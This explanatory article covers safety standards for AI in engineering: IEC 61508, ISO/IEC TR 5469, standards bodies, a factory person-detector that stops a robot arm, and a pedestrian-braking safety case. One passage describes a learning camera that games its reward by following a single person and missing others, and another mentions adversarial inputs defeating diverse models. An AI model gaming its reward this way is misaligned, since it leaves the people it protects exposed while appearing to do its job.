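# Safety standards and assurance frameworks for AI systems, and their use in other engineering

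## What a safety standard is, who writes them and what they require

A safety standard is a published document that sets out how to find the ways a product can injure people, how to reduce those dangers, and what evidence shows that they have been reduced enough. Engineers in machinery, aviation, medicine and road transport have used such standards for decades. Machine learning, in which software learns its behaviour from example data rather than following written rules, has led committees to revise old standards and write new ones for artificial intelligence (AI). Engineers use "assurance" to mean both justified confidence that a system is safe enough and the work of producing the evidence. An assurance framework organises that work.

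### A camera that stops a robot

*Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory version of a production hall at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems (IKS) in Munich. In the hall, workers, some carrying toolboxes or cartons, and driverless carts move around a fixed robot arm. Three ceiling cameras cover the area, and software trained on images decides whether a person is present. The arm must stop for a person but not for a cart. Factories usually keep people away from robots with fences and light barriers, or run the robots slowly. According to *PROTECT*, Fraunhofer IKS's account of the wider project, the commercial reason for using a camera is that the arm can run at full speed while nobody is near, slow down when a person enters an intermediate zone, and stop only when someone comes closer.

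The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), define the basic vocabulary in *Safety aspects* (2014), known as Guide 51, which they wrote for committees that draft safety standards. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a moving robot arm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Engineers can work separately on different parts of the probability: how often workers come within reach of the arm, how often it moves while one of them is there, and whether that person has a chance to step back.

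Such definitions have practical effects. Guide 51 counts damage to a cart as harm because a cart is property, but ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft revision of the basic machinery standard ISO 12100, limits harm to physical injury and damage to health. The Fraunhofer team let the arm keep moving beside a cart because they did not count a collision between the two as a safety hazard.

No machine with a moving arm is free of risk, so ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. They advise against using "safe" and "safety" as adjectives, since readers take them for a guarantee, and prefer "protective helmet" to "safety helmet". Tolerable risk is the level that people accept in a given setting. Guide 51 relates that level to the current values of society. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a report on AI in safety equipment that India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards'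 *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), relates it to the current state of the art. Under either definition, the tolerable level changes over time. If cheap cameras become able to detect people reliably, a risk that was tolerable without them may no longer be tolerable.

The camera's makers state the conditions in which it should work, because nobody can promise that it works everywhere. These conditions are called its operating domain. Kurzidem and colleagues borrowed the format from vehicle standards, which use the term operational design domain. Their operating domain covers dust, lighting, temperature, the layout of the hall and everything that moves in it. One entry covers people walking at up to 1,600 millimetres per second and moving their hands or legs at up to 2,000. Someone who runs through the hall is outside the domain, so the test results do not apply to them.

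Verification checks a product against its specification, while validation checks whether it does its job for the people who depend on it, in the place where they use it. Learned software is difficult to verify because no one can write an exact specification for a task such as recognizing a person from above. Kurzidem and colleagues treat the training data as the specification and use the operating domain to decide what the data should contain.

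They wanted fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, or one in 100,000 hours, a limit taken from the machinery standard ISO 13849-1. On a test set of 2,520 images, in which they had included many hard cases, the detector missed 1,897 of 7,532 labelled people, about 25%. However, the system need not act on a single image. If misses are independent, the probability of missing the same person in *n* consecutive images is 0.2518ⁿ, which falls below 10⁻⁵ at *n* = 9.

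The team point out that this works only if the misses are independent, and they found cases where the detector fails for a lasting reason. A worker who crouches to tie a shoe is still crouching nine images later, a person behind a large box is still behind it, and a fire-protection suit looks just as strange in the ninth image as in the first. Engineers call such a failure systematic, meaning that its cause lies in the design and it recurs until somebody changes the design. The units do not match either, since 0.2518⁹ is a probability per group of nine images and the limit is a rate per hour. At thirty images a second, an hour contains 12,000 such groups. With a person always in view, one would expect about 0.05 complete misses per hour, nearly five thousand times the limit. Not every miss would end in a collision, but the figure of nine images is not enough by itself to support the safety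 claim. The team do not rely on it alone and add a conventional motion detector as a fallback, which should catch the worker tying a shoe but would be of little use for someone lying unconscious on the floor.

### Design first, then guards, then information

The camera is one way to reduce the risk, and under the rules of the field it is not the one to try first. ISO/IEC prescribe a loop. The designer identifies the likely users, the intended use and the misuse that anyone could foresee, lists the hazards, estimates the risk from each, and reduces any risk that is not tolerable before going round again. For the reduction itself they fix an order of priority:

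1. Inherently safe design, which removes the hazard or weakens it. The arm could be lighter and slower, or the layout could give workers no reason to come near it.
2. Guards and protective devices, for whatever risk the design cannot reasonably remove. Fences, light barriers and the camera are all in this group.
3. Information for users, such as floor markings, warnings and training.

The order follows from how each measure fails. An arm designed to be light and slow stays that way, but experience shows that even well-designed guards break down or people get round them, and users may not follow instructions. ISO/IEC therefore do not let a manufacturer substitute a warning for a feasible guard or design change.

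A device that stops the arm performs a safety function, which brings equipment to a safe state when a specific hazard arises. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on such functions working correctly. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety equipment, defines four safety integrity levels, which grade how reliable these functions must be. The text adopted by the Bureau of Indian Standards covers AI only at the second step and gives no method for AI in inherently safe design or in information for users.

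### Two meanings of risk

Engineers and managers define risk differently, and AI standards use both definitions. TR 5469 gives them one after the other. IEC 61508 defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. ISO 31000, the general standard for risk management, defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the effect may be good or bad.

Under the engineering definition, the factory's risk is that the arm strikes somebody. The ISO 31000 definition also includes late deliveries caused by false alarms, a fine, a damaged reputation, and the chance that the new cell will outperform expectations. A board of directors has reason to consider all of these together, but a company can then report lower risk because its deliveries have become more reliable, even though the arm is just as likely to crush someone's hand. TR 5469 accepts both definitions as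 valid for AI and after that uses only the engineering one. A reader who sees "risk management" in an AI standard should therefore check which definition applies, because a requirement to manage risk to objectives does not necessarily require protecting people from injury.

### Products, organisations and arguments

A product standard sets requirements for the product itself. Machinery has a hierarchy of these standards, which ISO divides into three types. Type-A standards set out principles for all machines. Type-B standards cover one aspect, such as noise, or one safeguard, such as an interlocked gate. Type-C standards cover a particular kind of machine and take precedence where they differ from the general ones. Cameras already have their own specification, IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2022), which covers protective devices that use stereo vision.

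ISO/IEC advise drafters to express such requirements as measurable performance, for example the stopping distance of a mobile machine travelling at 20 km/h. A tester can check that with a tape measure. The equivalent for a system that detects people would be a maximum miss rate, but the miss rate depends on which people the tester puts in front of the camera, and on their poses and clothes.

A management system standard sets requirements for how an organisation assigns responsibility, reviews risks, keeps records and corrects mistakes. ISO/IEC 42001 does this for organisations that develop or use AI. A certificate under it is evidence that the camera's maker has orderly procedures, but not that the camera can detect a crouching worker.

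A safety case takes a different form. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting, and the maker has to construct it for each system. For the camera it could run as follows:

- Claim: within its operating domain, the system has fewer than one dangerous failure to stop the arm for a person in 100,000 hours.
- Argument: the cameras cover the area from several angles, the learned detector and the motion detector fail for different reasons, and either can stop the arm in time.
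- Evidence: miss rates for every pose, garment and degree of concealment in the domain, a test of how often both detectors fail together, and measured stopping times.

Laying out the case this way lets a critic see which steps to challenge. *此安全非彼安全* (in English, "Not All *anquan* Is the Same"; Zhao, 2026) describes recent work in which a safety case must also include its defeaters, the facts that would overturn a claim if they were true. The motionless worker is a defeater for the argument above, because both detectors may fail at once. A safety case is more flexible than a list of product requirements, which helps when a technology is too new for anyone to know the right list. But it depends heavily on the skill and independence of whoever reviews it.

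Conformity assessment is a check, by the maker or an outside body, that a product or organisation meets a standard or a law. For AI, it is more developed for organisations than for products. *International Standards on AI*, an overview from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), lists a 2025 standard, ISO/IEC 42006, for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. ISO/IEC 42007, which gives guidance on designing assessment schemes for AI systems themselves, was still a draft, open for comment until 3 November 2026. Fraunhofer IKS calls the safety of AI components an open issue and has asked certification authorities for their views on the camera.

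### From technical report to regulation

People often call all these documents standards, but they differ in authority. An international standard gives rules, guidelines or characteristics on which the members of ISO or IEC have reached consensus. According to ISO, a technical specification covers work still under development or a subject on which members cannot yet agree; users can apply it immediately, and it may later become a standard. A publicly available specification (PAS) meets an urgent need and lasts at most six years. A technical report provides information and may survey the state of the art, but it contains no requirements, so nobody can comply with one. Guidelines give advice. A regulation is a law that a public authority enforces.

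These distinctions determine what a maker of the robot camera can rely on. TR 5469 is a technical report, and its intended successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification. The part of the successor with worked examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, had only reached the end of its committee comment period in April 2026. The revision of ISO 12100 will add general measures for machines that use AI, but it was a draft under public enquiry until 14 September 2026, according to *Safety of machinery* (2026), a notice from the German standards institute DIN. Kurzidem and colleagues found no consolidated standard for learned safety functions outside automated driving, so they built their process around ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for road vehicles.

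Even a full standard is voluntary at the start. It can acquire force by several routes:

- Law. A legislature can require a standard by name, or reward those who follow it. The EU does the latter with harmonised standards, which it requests from European standards bodies. If a product complies with a harmonised standard that the EU has cited in its Official Journal, the European Commission explain, authorities presume that it satisfies the corresponding legal requirements, and the burden of proving otherwise falls on them.
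- Contract. A car manufacturer that buys the robot cell can write ISO 13849-1 into the purchase order, after which the supplier owes compliance as it owes delivery.
- Insurance. An insurer can make compliance a condition of cover, or charge more without it.
- Courts. After an accident, a judge may treat a published standard as evidence of what a careful manufacturer would have done, even if this manufacturer never undertook to follow it.

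The EU's AI Act is a regulation. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) dates the Act's publication to July 2024, with amendments in 2026 and full effect in 2028. The first standard written to support it is EN 18286, on quality management for AI providers, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced in July. It has applied as a harmonised standard since 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules. A provider may prove compliance another way, but then it isn't presumed to comply, as it would be if it followed the standard.

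### Who drafts and who votes

At ISO, experts write the standards and national standards bodies vote on them. A simple majority of the national bodies participating in a committee must approve a new project, and at least five of them must nominate experts, who act in their own capacity and not as national delegates. The draft then goes to all the national members. Under ISO's rules, it passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members approve and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. SC 42, a committee that ISO and IEC have run jointly since 2017 with an American secretariat, is mainly responsible for AI standards. ISO lists dozens of other committees and outside organisations that can read SC 42's documents, including Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation, but this access does not give them a national vote.

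In some other standards bodies, individual engineers or member companies vote. In UNECE, the United Nations body that makes vehicle rules, governments vote.

| Body | Who votes | An AI document | Its force |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC, joint committee SC 42 | National standards bodies | ISO/IEC 42001, AI management systems | Voluntary; outside bodies certify organisations |
| IEC SC 65A (industrial safety systems) | National committees of IEC | ISO/IEC TS 22440, with SC 42 | Technical specification in preparation |
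| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 (European AI standards) | National standards bodies in Europe | EN 18286, quality management | Voluntary; gives a presumption of compliance with part of the AI Act |
| ETSI (European telecommunications) | Member organisations, including companies; national bodies for full European standards | TS 104 223, security of AI systems | Voluntary technical specification |
| SAE (vehicles and aircraft) | Individual experts on the committee | J3016, levels of driving automation | Voluntary recommended practice |
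| EUROCAE (aviation equipment) | Experts from member organisations, by consensus | ED-324, machine learning in aircraft, with SAE | Voluntary; an aviation authority can accept it as a way to comply |
| UL (product safety, United States) | A committee balanced between makers, users and other interests | UL 4600, autonomous products | Voluntary |
| IEEE (electrical engineers) | Individuals or organisations in the ballot group | IEEE 7001, transparency of autonomous systems | Voluntary |
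| NIST (United States government agency) | Nobody; the agency decides after public comment | AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary guidance |
| UNECE (vehicle regulations) | Governments that have joined its agreements | The 2026 regulation on automated driving | Binding in countries that apply it |
| TC260 (Chinese cybersecurity standards) | Members of the committee | GB/T 45654, generative AI services | Recommended national standard |

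The more legal weight a standard has, the more it matters who writes it. Experts join JTC 21 through their national standards bodies, and the European Commission sends observers who attend meetings but don't draft. Authorities will presume that anyone who follows the resulting standards has obeyed the law, so these committees do much to determine what the law requires in practice. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make that work easier for the public to follow.

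Chinese documents can also be difficult for foreign readers because the word *anquan* means both safety, which concerns harm that a system does to its surroundings, and security, which concerns harm that attackers do to the system. Many languages have a single word for the two, according to Electropedia's *safety* (2013), an entry in IEC's online vocabulary. Zhao shows that *anquan* appears in the titles of both GB/T 20438, the Chinese counterpart of IEC 61508, and GB/T 22239, which is about protecting computer networks. TC260 is a cybersecurity committee, so an *anquan* requirement from it may have nothing to do with physical injury.

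Zhao proposes that engineers keep *anquan* for safety and use *anbao*, a word familiar from guarding and diplomatic protection, for security. Reviewers whose documents use one word for both may miss security problems that undermine a safety claim. For example, suppose a carmaker argues that its automated vehicle has a countermeasure for every hazard it has identified. An attacker then gets past the signature check on a software update and changes the threshold at which the car recognises an object, which defeats the carmaker's claim. The reviewers may have asked only whether the list of hazards was complete, and not for evidence about the signature check.

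## AI in industrial safety functions: IEC 61508 and ISO/IEC TR 5469

IEC 61508 sets out how to decide how reliable a safety function, such as the Munich camera's, must be and how to show that it is that reliable. Committees for particular industries derive their own standards from IEC 61508, and engineers apply it directly where no industry standard exists. The second edition, from 2010, was written for software that people first specify and then write. IEC and ISO committees are now working out how much of it can apply to software that learns from data.

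### Random and systematic failure

A relay in the arm's stop circuit can weld shut after years of use. Nobody can predict which relay will fail or when, but a manufacturer with records of thousands of relays can estimate the rate. Engineers call this a random hardware failure and handle it by measuring failure rates, adding spare channels and testing the parts at intervals. Software does not wear out, so its failures are systematic, and a spare channel that runs the same program repeats them.

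ISO/IEC TR 5469, in the text adopted by the Bureau of Indian Standards, explains that safety engineers concentrated on random failures when safety functions consisted of hardware, and turned to systematic failures as software took over. Engineers could calculate the probability of random failures, but the draft third edition of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025) acknowledges that the probability of systematic failures generally cannot be quantified. By convention, a manufacturer who meets all the requirements of the standard may therefore claim that the function achieves its target failure rate. The requirements include writing the specification, reviewing the design, choosing a programming language and controlling later changes.

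IEC bases these requirements on industrial experience and judgement, so the claim is only as reliable as that experience. Engineers have decades of experience with conventional software but very little with neural networks in safety functions, and this is a more basic problem than any of the technical ones below. Random hardware faults, by contrast, raise few new questions. TR 5469 cites studies in which deep neural networks were fairly resistant to soft errors, such as a flipped bit in memory.

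### The four safety integrity levels

Each of the four safety integrity levels (SILs) allows a tenth of the dangerous failures of the level below. If a function has to act no more than once a year, engineers measure failures by the average probability that it fails when needed. If it has to act more often or continuously, they use the number of dangerous failures per hour.

| Level | Low demand: probability of dangerous failure on demand | High or continuous demand: dangerous failures per hour |
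|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The SIL scales stop at 10⁻⁵ per demand and 10⁻⁹ per hour because the IEC considers these the best that relatively complex electronic systems can currently achieve. The Fraunhofer team's limit of 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour is at the least strict end of the SIL 1 range.

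Designers derive the required safety integrity level (SIL) from an analysis of the hazards, because IEC 61508 does not prescribe a level for any application. A SIL applies to a whole safety function, which for a robot camera runs from the lens through the computer to the brake. Engineers can apply the standard to a single part, but that part does not receive a final SIL. A supplier's "SIL 2 camera" is therefore at most a camera suitable for use in a SIL 2 function.

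### Why learned software does not fit

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 lists software techniques in tables, with a recommendation for each technique at each safety integrity level (SIL). AI has one entry in the software architecture table, "artificial intelligence – fault correction", which refers to software that works out how to recover from a fault. The committee made no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1 and advised against it at SIL 2, 3 and 4. A designer who wanted to use it despite that advice had to justify the choice to the assessor. The entry covers only fault correction, not AI as a whole, and it predates deep networks that were good at finding people in images. TR 5469 reports that the entry is under review and that some other safety standards forbid AI outright.

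A greater obstacle is that most of the other techniques require a specification. In conventional software, an engineer can trace each safety requirement to the code that implements it and the test that checks it. A learned detector's only specification is its training images, and nobody can identify the part of the network that implements "stop for a crouching worker".

Fixes to a trained model can also interfere with one another. Adding a thousand pictures of crouching workers and retraining the detector may change how it responds to everything else, including people in fire-protection suits. In a conventional program, a programmer can usually add a rule for one danger without changing the rest of the program, and test that rule separately.

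Testing has a similar problem. Safety engineers measure how much of a program their tests have run, for example whether every branch has run at least once. Deep networks typically have no branches, so a tester can run every line of the code with a single photograph and still know almost nothing about how the network will handle the next one.

Finally, the factory may change after the tests. TR 5469 distinguishes two kinds of drift. In data drift, the inputs change, perhaps because someone has installed new lamps or replaced a sensor. In concept drift, the correct output changes even though the inputs look the same. For example, if the factory speeds up a machine, a distance that was safe for the operator before may now be too short, but a model trained on the old speed will still classify it as safe.

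### Usage levels and technology classes

How much these problems matter depends on the job that the AI does. TR 5469 therefore sorts designs in two ways. Usage levels describe the AI's relation to the safety function:

- A1: the AI is inside the safety equipment and can make decisions automatically. The person detector in Munich is an example.
- A2: the AI is inside the safety equipment but cannot make such decisions. It might only report that a lens is dirty.
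- B1 and B2: engineers use AI only while they develop the function. The two levels differ, as A1 and A2 do, in whether automated decisions are possible.
- C: the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly. Scheduling software that sends more workers past the arm makes the function act more often.
- D: the AI is outside the safety function and cannot affect it, because engineers have separated the two, for instance with a software sandbox.

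Technology classes describe how far engineers can show that the AI is safe. Engineers can develop and review class I AI under existing safety standards. This class includes simple models whose settings an expert has chosen by hand, and learned models that experts have analysed and verified after training. For class II, existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk as much as necessary. For class III, they know of no such methods. One product can contain components of different classes. For example, the software libraries that run a neural network may be class I, while the network itself is class II or III.

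| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, B1, B2, C | Existing safety standards | Existing standards and an appropriate set of further requirements | No adequate methods known |
| D | Existing safety standards | Existing safety standards | Existing safety standards |

At every level except D, the model must finish learning before anyone relies on it. To show what can go wrong when a system learns from its surroundings, the drafters describe a camera that is rewarded for detecting people. It may find that the best strategy is to follow one person around the building, and so miss what happens elsewhere.

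ISO/IEC TR 5469 presents the table as an example, and for class II it leaves readers to choose the "appropriate set" of requirements from a survey of the literature. The boundary between classes II and III is also partly open to argument. A network is in class II if its developers can find methods that make it safe enough, so the same network might be in class II for a team with a well-defined hall and good data, and in class III for a team without them.

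The scheme's most useful feature may be that a designer can change the usage level without changing the AI. If a team cannot justify letting the learned detector stop the arm, they can give that job to a conventional light curtain. The camera is then used at level C, where it only slows the arm early as an extra precaution that safety does not depend on. A class III model can be used only at level D. For example, a large neural network could plan the arm's movements, provided that a conventional safety function stops the arm and the network cannot interfere with that function.

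### Three stages of evidence

For class II, TR 5469 recommends a three-stage realization principle. The stages are acquiring data, inducing knowledge from the data and from human expertise, and processing inputs into outputs. At each stage, engineers choose the properties they want, break these down into topics, look for methods that address each topic, and derive acceptance criteria from the methods. They then have to show that the criteria fit a general rule for acceptable risk, such as reducing risk as low as reasonably practicable. The stages are meant to make engineers treat data as part of the design, not to set a timetable for the project.

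ISO/IEC TR 5469 applies the principle to a mobile robot that carries materials around a warehouse. A neural network estimates distances from camera images. Conventional software turns the resulting depth image into a three-dimensional view, checks it for a safety violation and stops the motor if it finds one. Only the network and the depth image depend on machine learning, and TR 5469 leaves the rest to existing standards.

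The network's task in this design is easier to check than the task of the network in Munich, because a tester can measure a distance, whereas a detector of people needs a definition of what counts as a person in an image. Open questions include how the training images relate to the warehouse where the robot will work, and how ageing hardware affects the network. The proposed assessment of accuracy uses measures for single pixels, whole images, sequences of images and the complete data set, along with a rule, fixed in advance, for when testing may stop.

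They conclude that the network is in class II. But they analyze only one property in detail, whether engineers can verify the network, and state that the same analysis applies to the others. They give a good list of questions for someone who wants to build the robot, but that person has to work out the answers, including the acceptable error rate and the number of images.

They are more specific about test data. Engineers should check four things:

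- Does the data set include every dangerous scenario from the hazard analysis?
- Does it cover the reasonable variations of each scenario?
- Is there enough varied data for each?
- Do the results stay stable when an image changes in ways that a person would consider unimportant?

The second check can become impossible if taken literally. If ten attributes of a scene, such as clothing, posture and lighting, can each take five values, there are 5¹⁰ combinations, or nearly ten million. For moderately demanding applications, TR 5469 suggests a method from software testing that requires every pair of values from different attributes to occur together in at least one test. The ten attributes give 45 pairs of attributes and 1,125 pairs of values, which a few dozen well-chosen scenes can cover. These tests can still miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine, such as when a worker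 is crouching, in a fire suit and in poor light. For more serious risks, engineers can require the tests to cover every combination of three values.

### Monitors, limits and second opinions

Some errors will remain however good the data is, so Clause 10 of TR 5469 covers the equipment around the learned component. It favors a design that tolerates a failure over one that relies only on improving the AI, and it describes three main arrangements, any of which may be sufficient.

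In detection and switching, a monitor watches the learned component and switches to a simpler backup, which may only cut the power, when something looks wrong. The monitor can check whether an input resembles the training data, whether an output lies within known bounds, or how confident the network is. None of these checks is reliable for images. Simple bounds are unlikely to reveal gaps in data with many dimensions, and classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence. A check on the output alone would also find nothing unusual when a person detector misses someone, because "nobody there" is its output for most of the working day.

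A supervision function, which some engineers call a safety cage, works differently. A conventional component calculates which actions are safe at the moment and blocks the rest, whatever the AI proposes. Suppose a learned controller chooses the speed *v* of the robot arm while a person walks towards it at speed *u*. The supervisor needs time *t* to react, and the brakes then slow the arm at a rate *a*. The arm stops before the two meet if the distance *d* between them satisfies

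*d* > *vt* + *v*²/2*a* + *u*(*t* + *v*/*a*).

The first two terms are the distance the arm covers while reacting and braking, and the last is the distance the person covers in the same time. If the person is one metre away and walks at 1.6 metres per second, and the arm reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes at 5 metres per second squared, the supervisor would limit the arm to just under 1.5 metres per second. Engineers can check this formula completely, which they cannot do for the learned controller.

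TR 5469 warns that if the limits are too tight, the AI ends up imitating the limiter and there is no point in having the AI. Where a machine cannot react at once, engineers can set the limits with barrier functions, a method from control theory for finding a set of states that the machine will not leave under a conventional controller. The resulting limits are usually cautious.

The formula requires a measurement of *d*. If that measurement comes from the learned camera, the supervisor's calculation will also omit anyone the camera misses. Supervision is therefore much more useful for an AI that chooses actions than for one that perceives, unless a separate sensor measures *d*. Human supervision is not always reliable either. The drafters give the example of an automated car that slows down for black ice and a driver who sees no reason for the caution and takes over.

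The third arrangement is redundancy, in which several models examine the same scene and the system combines their answers or takes a vote. This protects against a systematic failure only if the models differ. Three networks trained on the same photographs, none of which shows a crouching worker, may well all miss one and report that the hall is empty. ISO/IEC TR 5469 recommends using different teams, labelling rules, training data and sensors, but acknowledges that diversity has no single measure. It also cites research in which a combination of diverse models did not always withstand inputs that attackers had designed to mislead them.

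These arrangements, like the rest of TR 5469, apply only to the second step of risk reduction, which is guards and protective devices. None of them would make a class III model acceptable inside a safety function.

### How reliable must the camera be?

As a simplified example of what the levels require of a learned detector, suppose that about once a year someone walks into the arm's cell while the arm is moving. Every failure to stop causes an injury, and the hazard analysis has set the tolerable rate at one injury in 500 years. With one demand a year, the function may fail on at most 1 in 500 demands, a probability of 0.002, which is in the range of SIL 2. A detector that misses one person in 100 fails with probability 0.01, five times the limit, even if the computer and the brakes never fail.

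Now suppose that the developer has a better detector and wants to prove it. If the probability of failure is *p* and the demands are independent, the chance of getting through *n* of them without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that *p* is no higher than 0.002, the developer needs a test that a detector with exactly that failure rate would pass by luck no more than one time in 20:

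(1 − 0.002)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≈ ln 20 / 0.002 ≈ 1,500.

At one demand a year, collecting this evidence in the factory would take 1,500 years, so the developer has to stage the demands. A detector that misses one person in 100 has about a three in ten million chance of passing. But a detector that misses one in 1,000, half the allowed rate, still passes only 22% of the time. If it fails once, the developer needs about 2,370 demands in total for the same confidence. A developer should therefore aim for a failure rate well below the limit or budget for a much longer test.

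For functions that operate continuously, the same formula gives the required failure-free operating time in hours. Showing fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour takes about 300,000 hours, or 34 years, without a failure. Showing fewer than 10⁻⁹ takes about 340,000 years. Testing alone therefore cannot establish the strictest levels for any system, whether or not it uses AI.

TR 5469 also calls for deriving the size of a test from the target failure rate and the required confidence, and it stresses that this assumes the test resembles real use. Fifteen hundred frames of the same worker crossing the hall are closer to one demand than to 1,500. TR 5469 suggests including rare but dangerous events more often than they really occur. The developer must then weight the results by how common each event is, or the fraction of misses will not be the probability of failure on demand. The 25% miss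 rate in Munich came from images that included many hard cases, so it does not predict how often the camera would miss people on an ordinary day.

In *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), an article published by the Finnish consultancy Gofore, Anton Alexeev considers it an open question how much statistical testing of such algorithms is enough. He expects the subject to be ready at about the same time as a reliable app for telling edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. The formula doesn't settle his question, because it gives the number of demands only after someone has made the harder decision of which people, clothes and lighting they should include.

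A second device can make the target easier to reach. Suppose the factory adds a conventional sensor that fails one time in 20, which is poor by the standards of safety equipment. If the two fail independently, both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, a quarter of what the hazard analysis permits. Now suppose that a tenth of the detector's misses also defeat the sensor. The result is

0.01 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.00145.

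This is still within the limit but nearly three times as high, and the shared failures account for more than two-thirds of it. A sensor of the same type that failed only in the shared cases would reduce the total only to 0.001. If the shared fraction rises above about 16%, the pair no longer meets the target. The type of sensor therefore matters more than its quality. For instance, a pressure-sensitive mat would detect a motionless worker whom both the camera and a motion detector may miss.

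Even a convincing figure of 0.00145 would not make this a SIL 2 function, because IEC 61508 also requires the manufacturer to meet the requirements against systematic failure. The third edition distinguishes more clearly between the level a function requires and the "systematic capability" its design achieves. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), the final draft of the general part, also adds more detailed requirements on people's competence and on how independent the assessors must be. A manufacturer knows how to meet these requirements for the mat, but for the network it has to say which techniques will replace those that assume a specification exists, and persuade an assessor that they are adequate.

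### The third edition and TS 22440

The new edition is meant to help with that, but it has not been published yet. Voting on the general part closed on 13 November 2026, and IEC still had it in development in the middle of that month. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*, a notice from an industry group that nominates members to the British committee, gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. Until then, the 2010 edition remains the published standard.

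The general part of the 2025 draft covered class I software without conditions, and class II software only in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440, the planned successor to TR 5469. It did not mention class III in this provision, although IEC allowed engineers to apply safety integrity levels to the hardware that runs software of any class. The public summary of the final draft keeps the term "software technology class" and the references to outside guidance, but it does not list the classes or repeat the condition for class II. Manufacturers will have to wait for the full text to learn whether the committee kept the 2025 wording.

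TS 22440 is further behind, and its worked examples were still at the committee stage in April 2026. According to DIN, the first part sets requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards. Manufacturers will therefore have requirements to comply with. The second part gives guidance.

If IEC publishes the third edition first and has kept the 2025 wording, the standard will refer a company with a class II detector to an unfinished document. Makers of industrial machinery depend more on these texts because the EU has removed machinery from the AI Act's high-risk rules. In the meantime, a company that wants to use a camera with a machine-learning model to stop a robot can organise its argument using TR 5469, but it has to agree with its assessor on how much evidence is enough.

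## A pedestrian detector for emergency braking: ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and the AMLAS method

Carmakers have more specific guidance on learned components than makers of factory robots. ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to the electronics in road vehicles, ISO 21448 covers systems that have to understand their surroundings, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI. Very few complete safety cases for learned components are public. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents one for SMIRK, an open-source system that brakes for pedestrians in a driving simulator. The paper predates ISO/PAS 8800, and researchers now test much newer detectors, but it remains useful because the team released the requirements, images, code and test results that readers need to check the argument.

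### Harm without a fault

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a broken wire in the brake circuit or an error in the code. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where it could happen, and how well the driver can control the hazard. These ratings together determine an automotive safety integrity level from A to D, the counterpart of the SIL.

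A car can also run someone over when its camera, computer and brakes all work as designed, for example because the detector fails to recognize a person in an unusual coat. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), known as ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise because the specification left something out, such as people lying on the road, or because a sensor or algorithm is not good enough for its task. The standard includes reasonably foreseeable misuse but excludes cyberattacks and deliberate abuse, so the SMIRK team made no argument about attackers.

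ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas:

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | Area 1 | Area 4 |
| Hazardous | Area 2 | Area 3 |

Engineers start with the hazardous scenarios they know. They identify what triggers each one, test how the system responds, and change the design or narrow the operating domain if the response is not acceptable. A successful change moves the scenario from Area 2 to Area 1. They then search for unknown scenarios, for instance by driving in varied traffic. Each discovery moves a scenario from Area 3 to Area 2, where they can work on it. *PCICF* (2025), a study of pedestrian crossings, takes from ISO 21448 an example of a scenario that is unknown until an engineer records it: an algorithm ignores a skateboarder because skateboarders move faster than the pedestrians in its training data.

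Nobody can show that Area 3 is empty, so the developer estimates the remaining risk. If a test fleet drives for 10,000 hours without meeting a new hazardous scenario, the calculation used earlier for the robot's stop function gives 95% confidence that such scenarios occur less often than about once every 3,300 hours. This holds only if customers drive in the same places and conditions as the fleet.

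### Scope and requirements

ISO 21448 applies to the whole system and does not specify what evidence a developer should collect about a neural network. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York set out a method for that part of the safety case in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021). Its six stages are scoping, requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. Developers finish each stage by filling in a template for an argument, and they produce 34 documents over the whole process. According to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), AMLAS is meant for models that learn from labelled examples before release.

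At the scoping stage, the SMIRK team described the system and decided which safety requirements the learned part had to meet. A radar detects an object and calculates the time to a collision. If that is less than four seconds, the software sends the latest camera image to a neural network that looks for pedestrians. If the network finds one, a second network checks whether the image resembles the training data, and simple rules reject impossible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the detection passes both checks, SMIRK brakes with full force.

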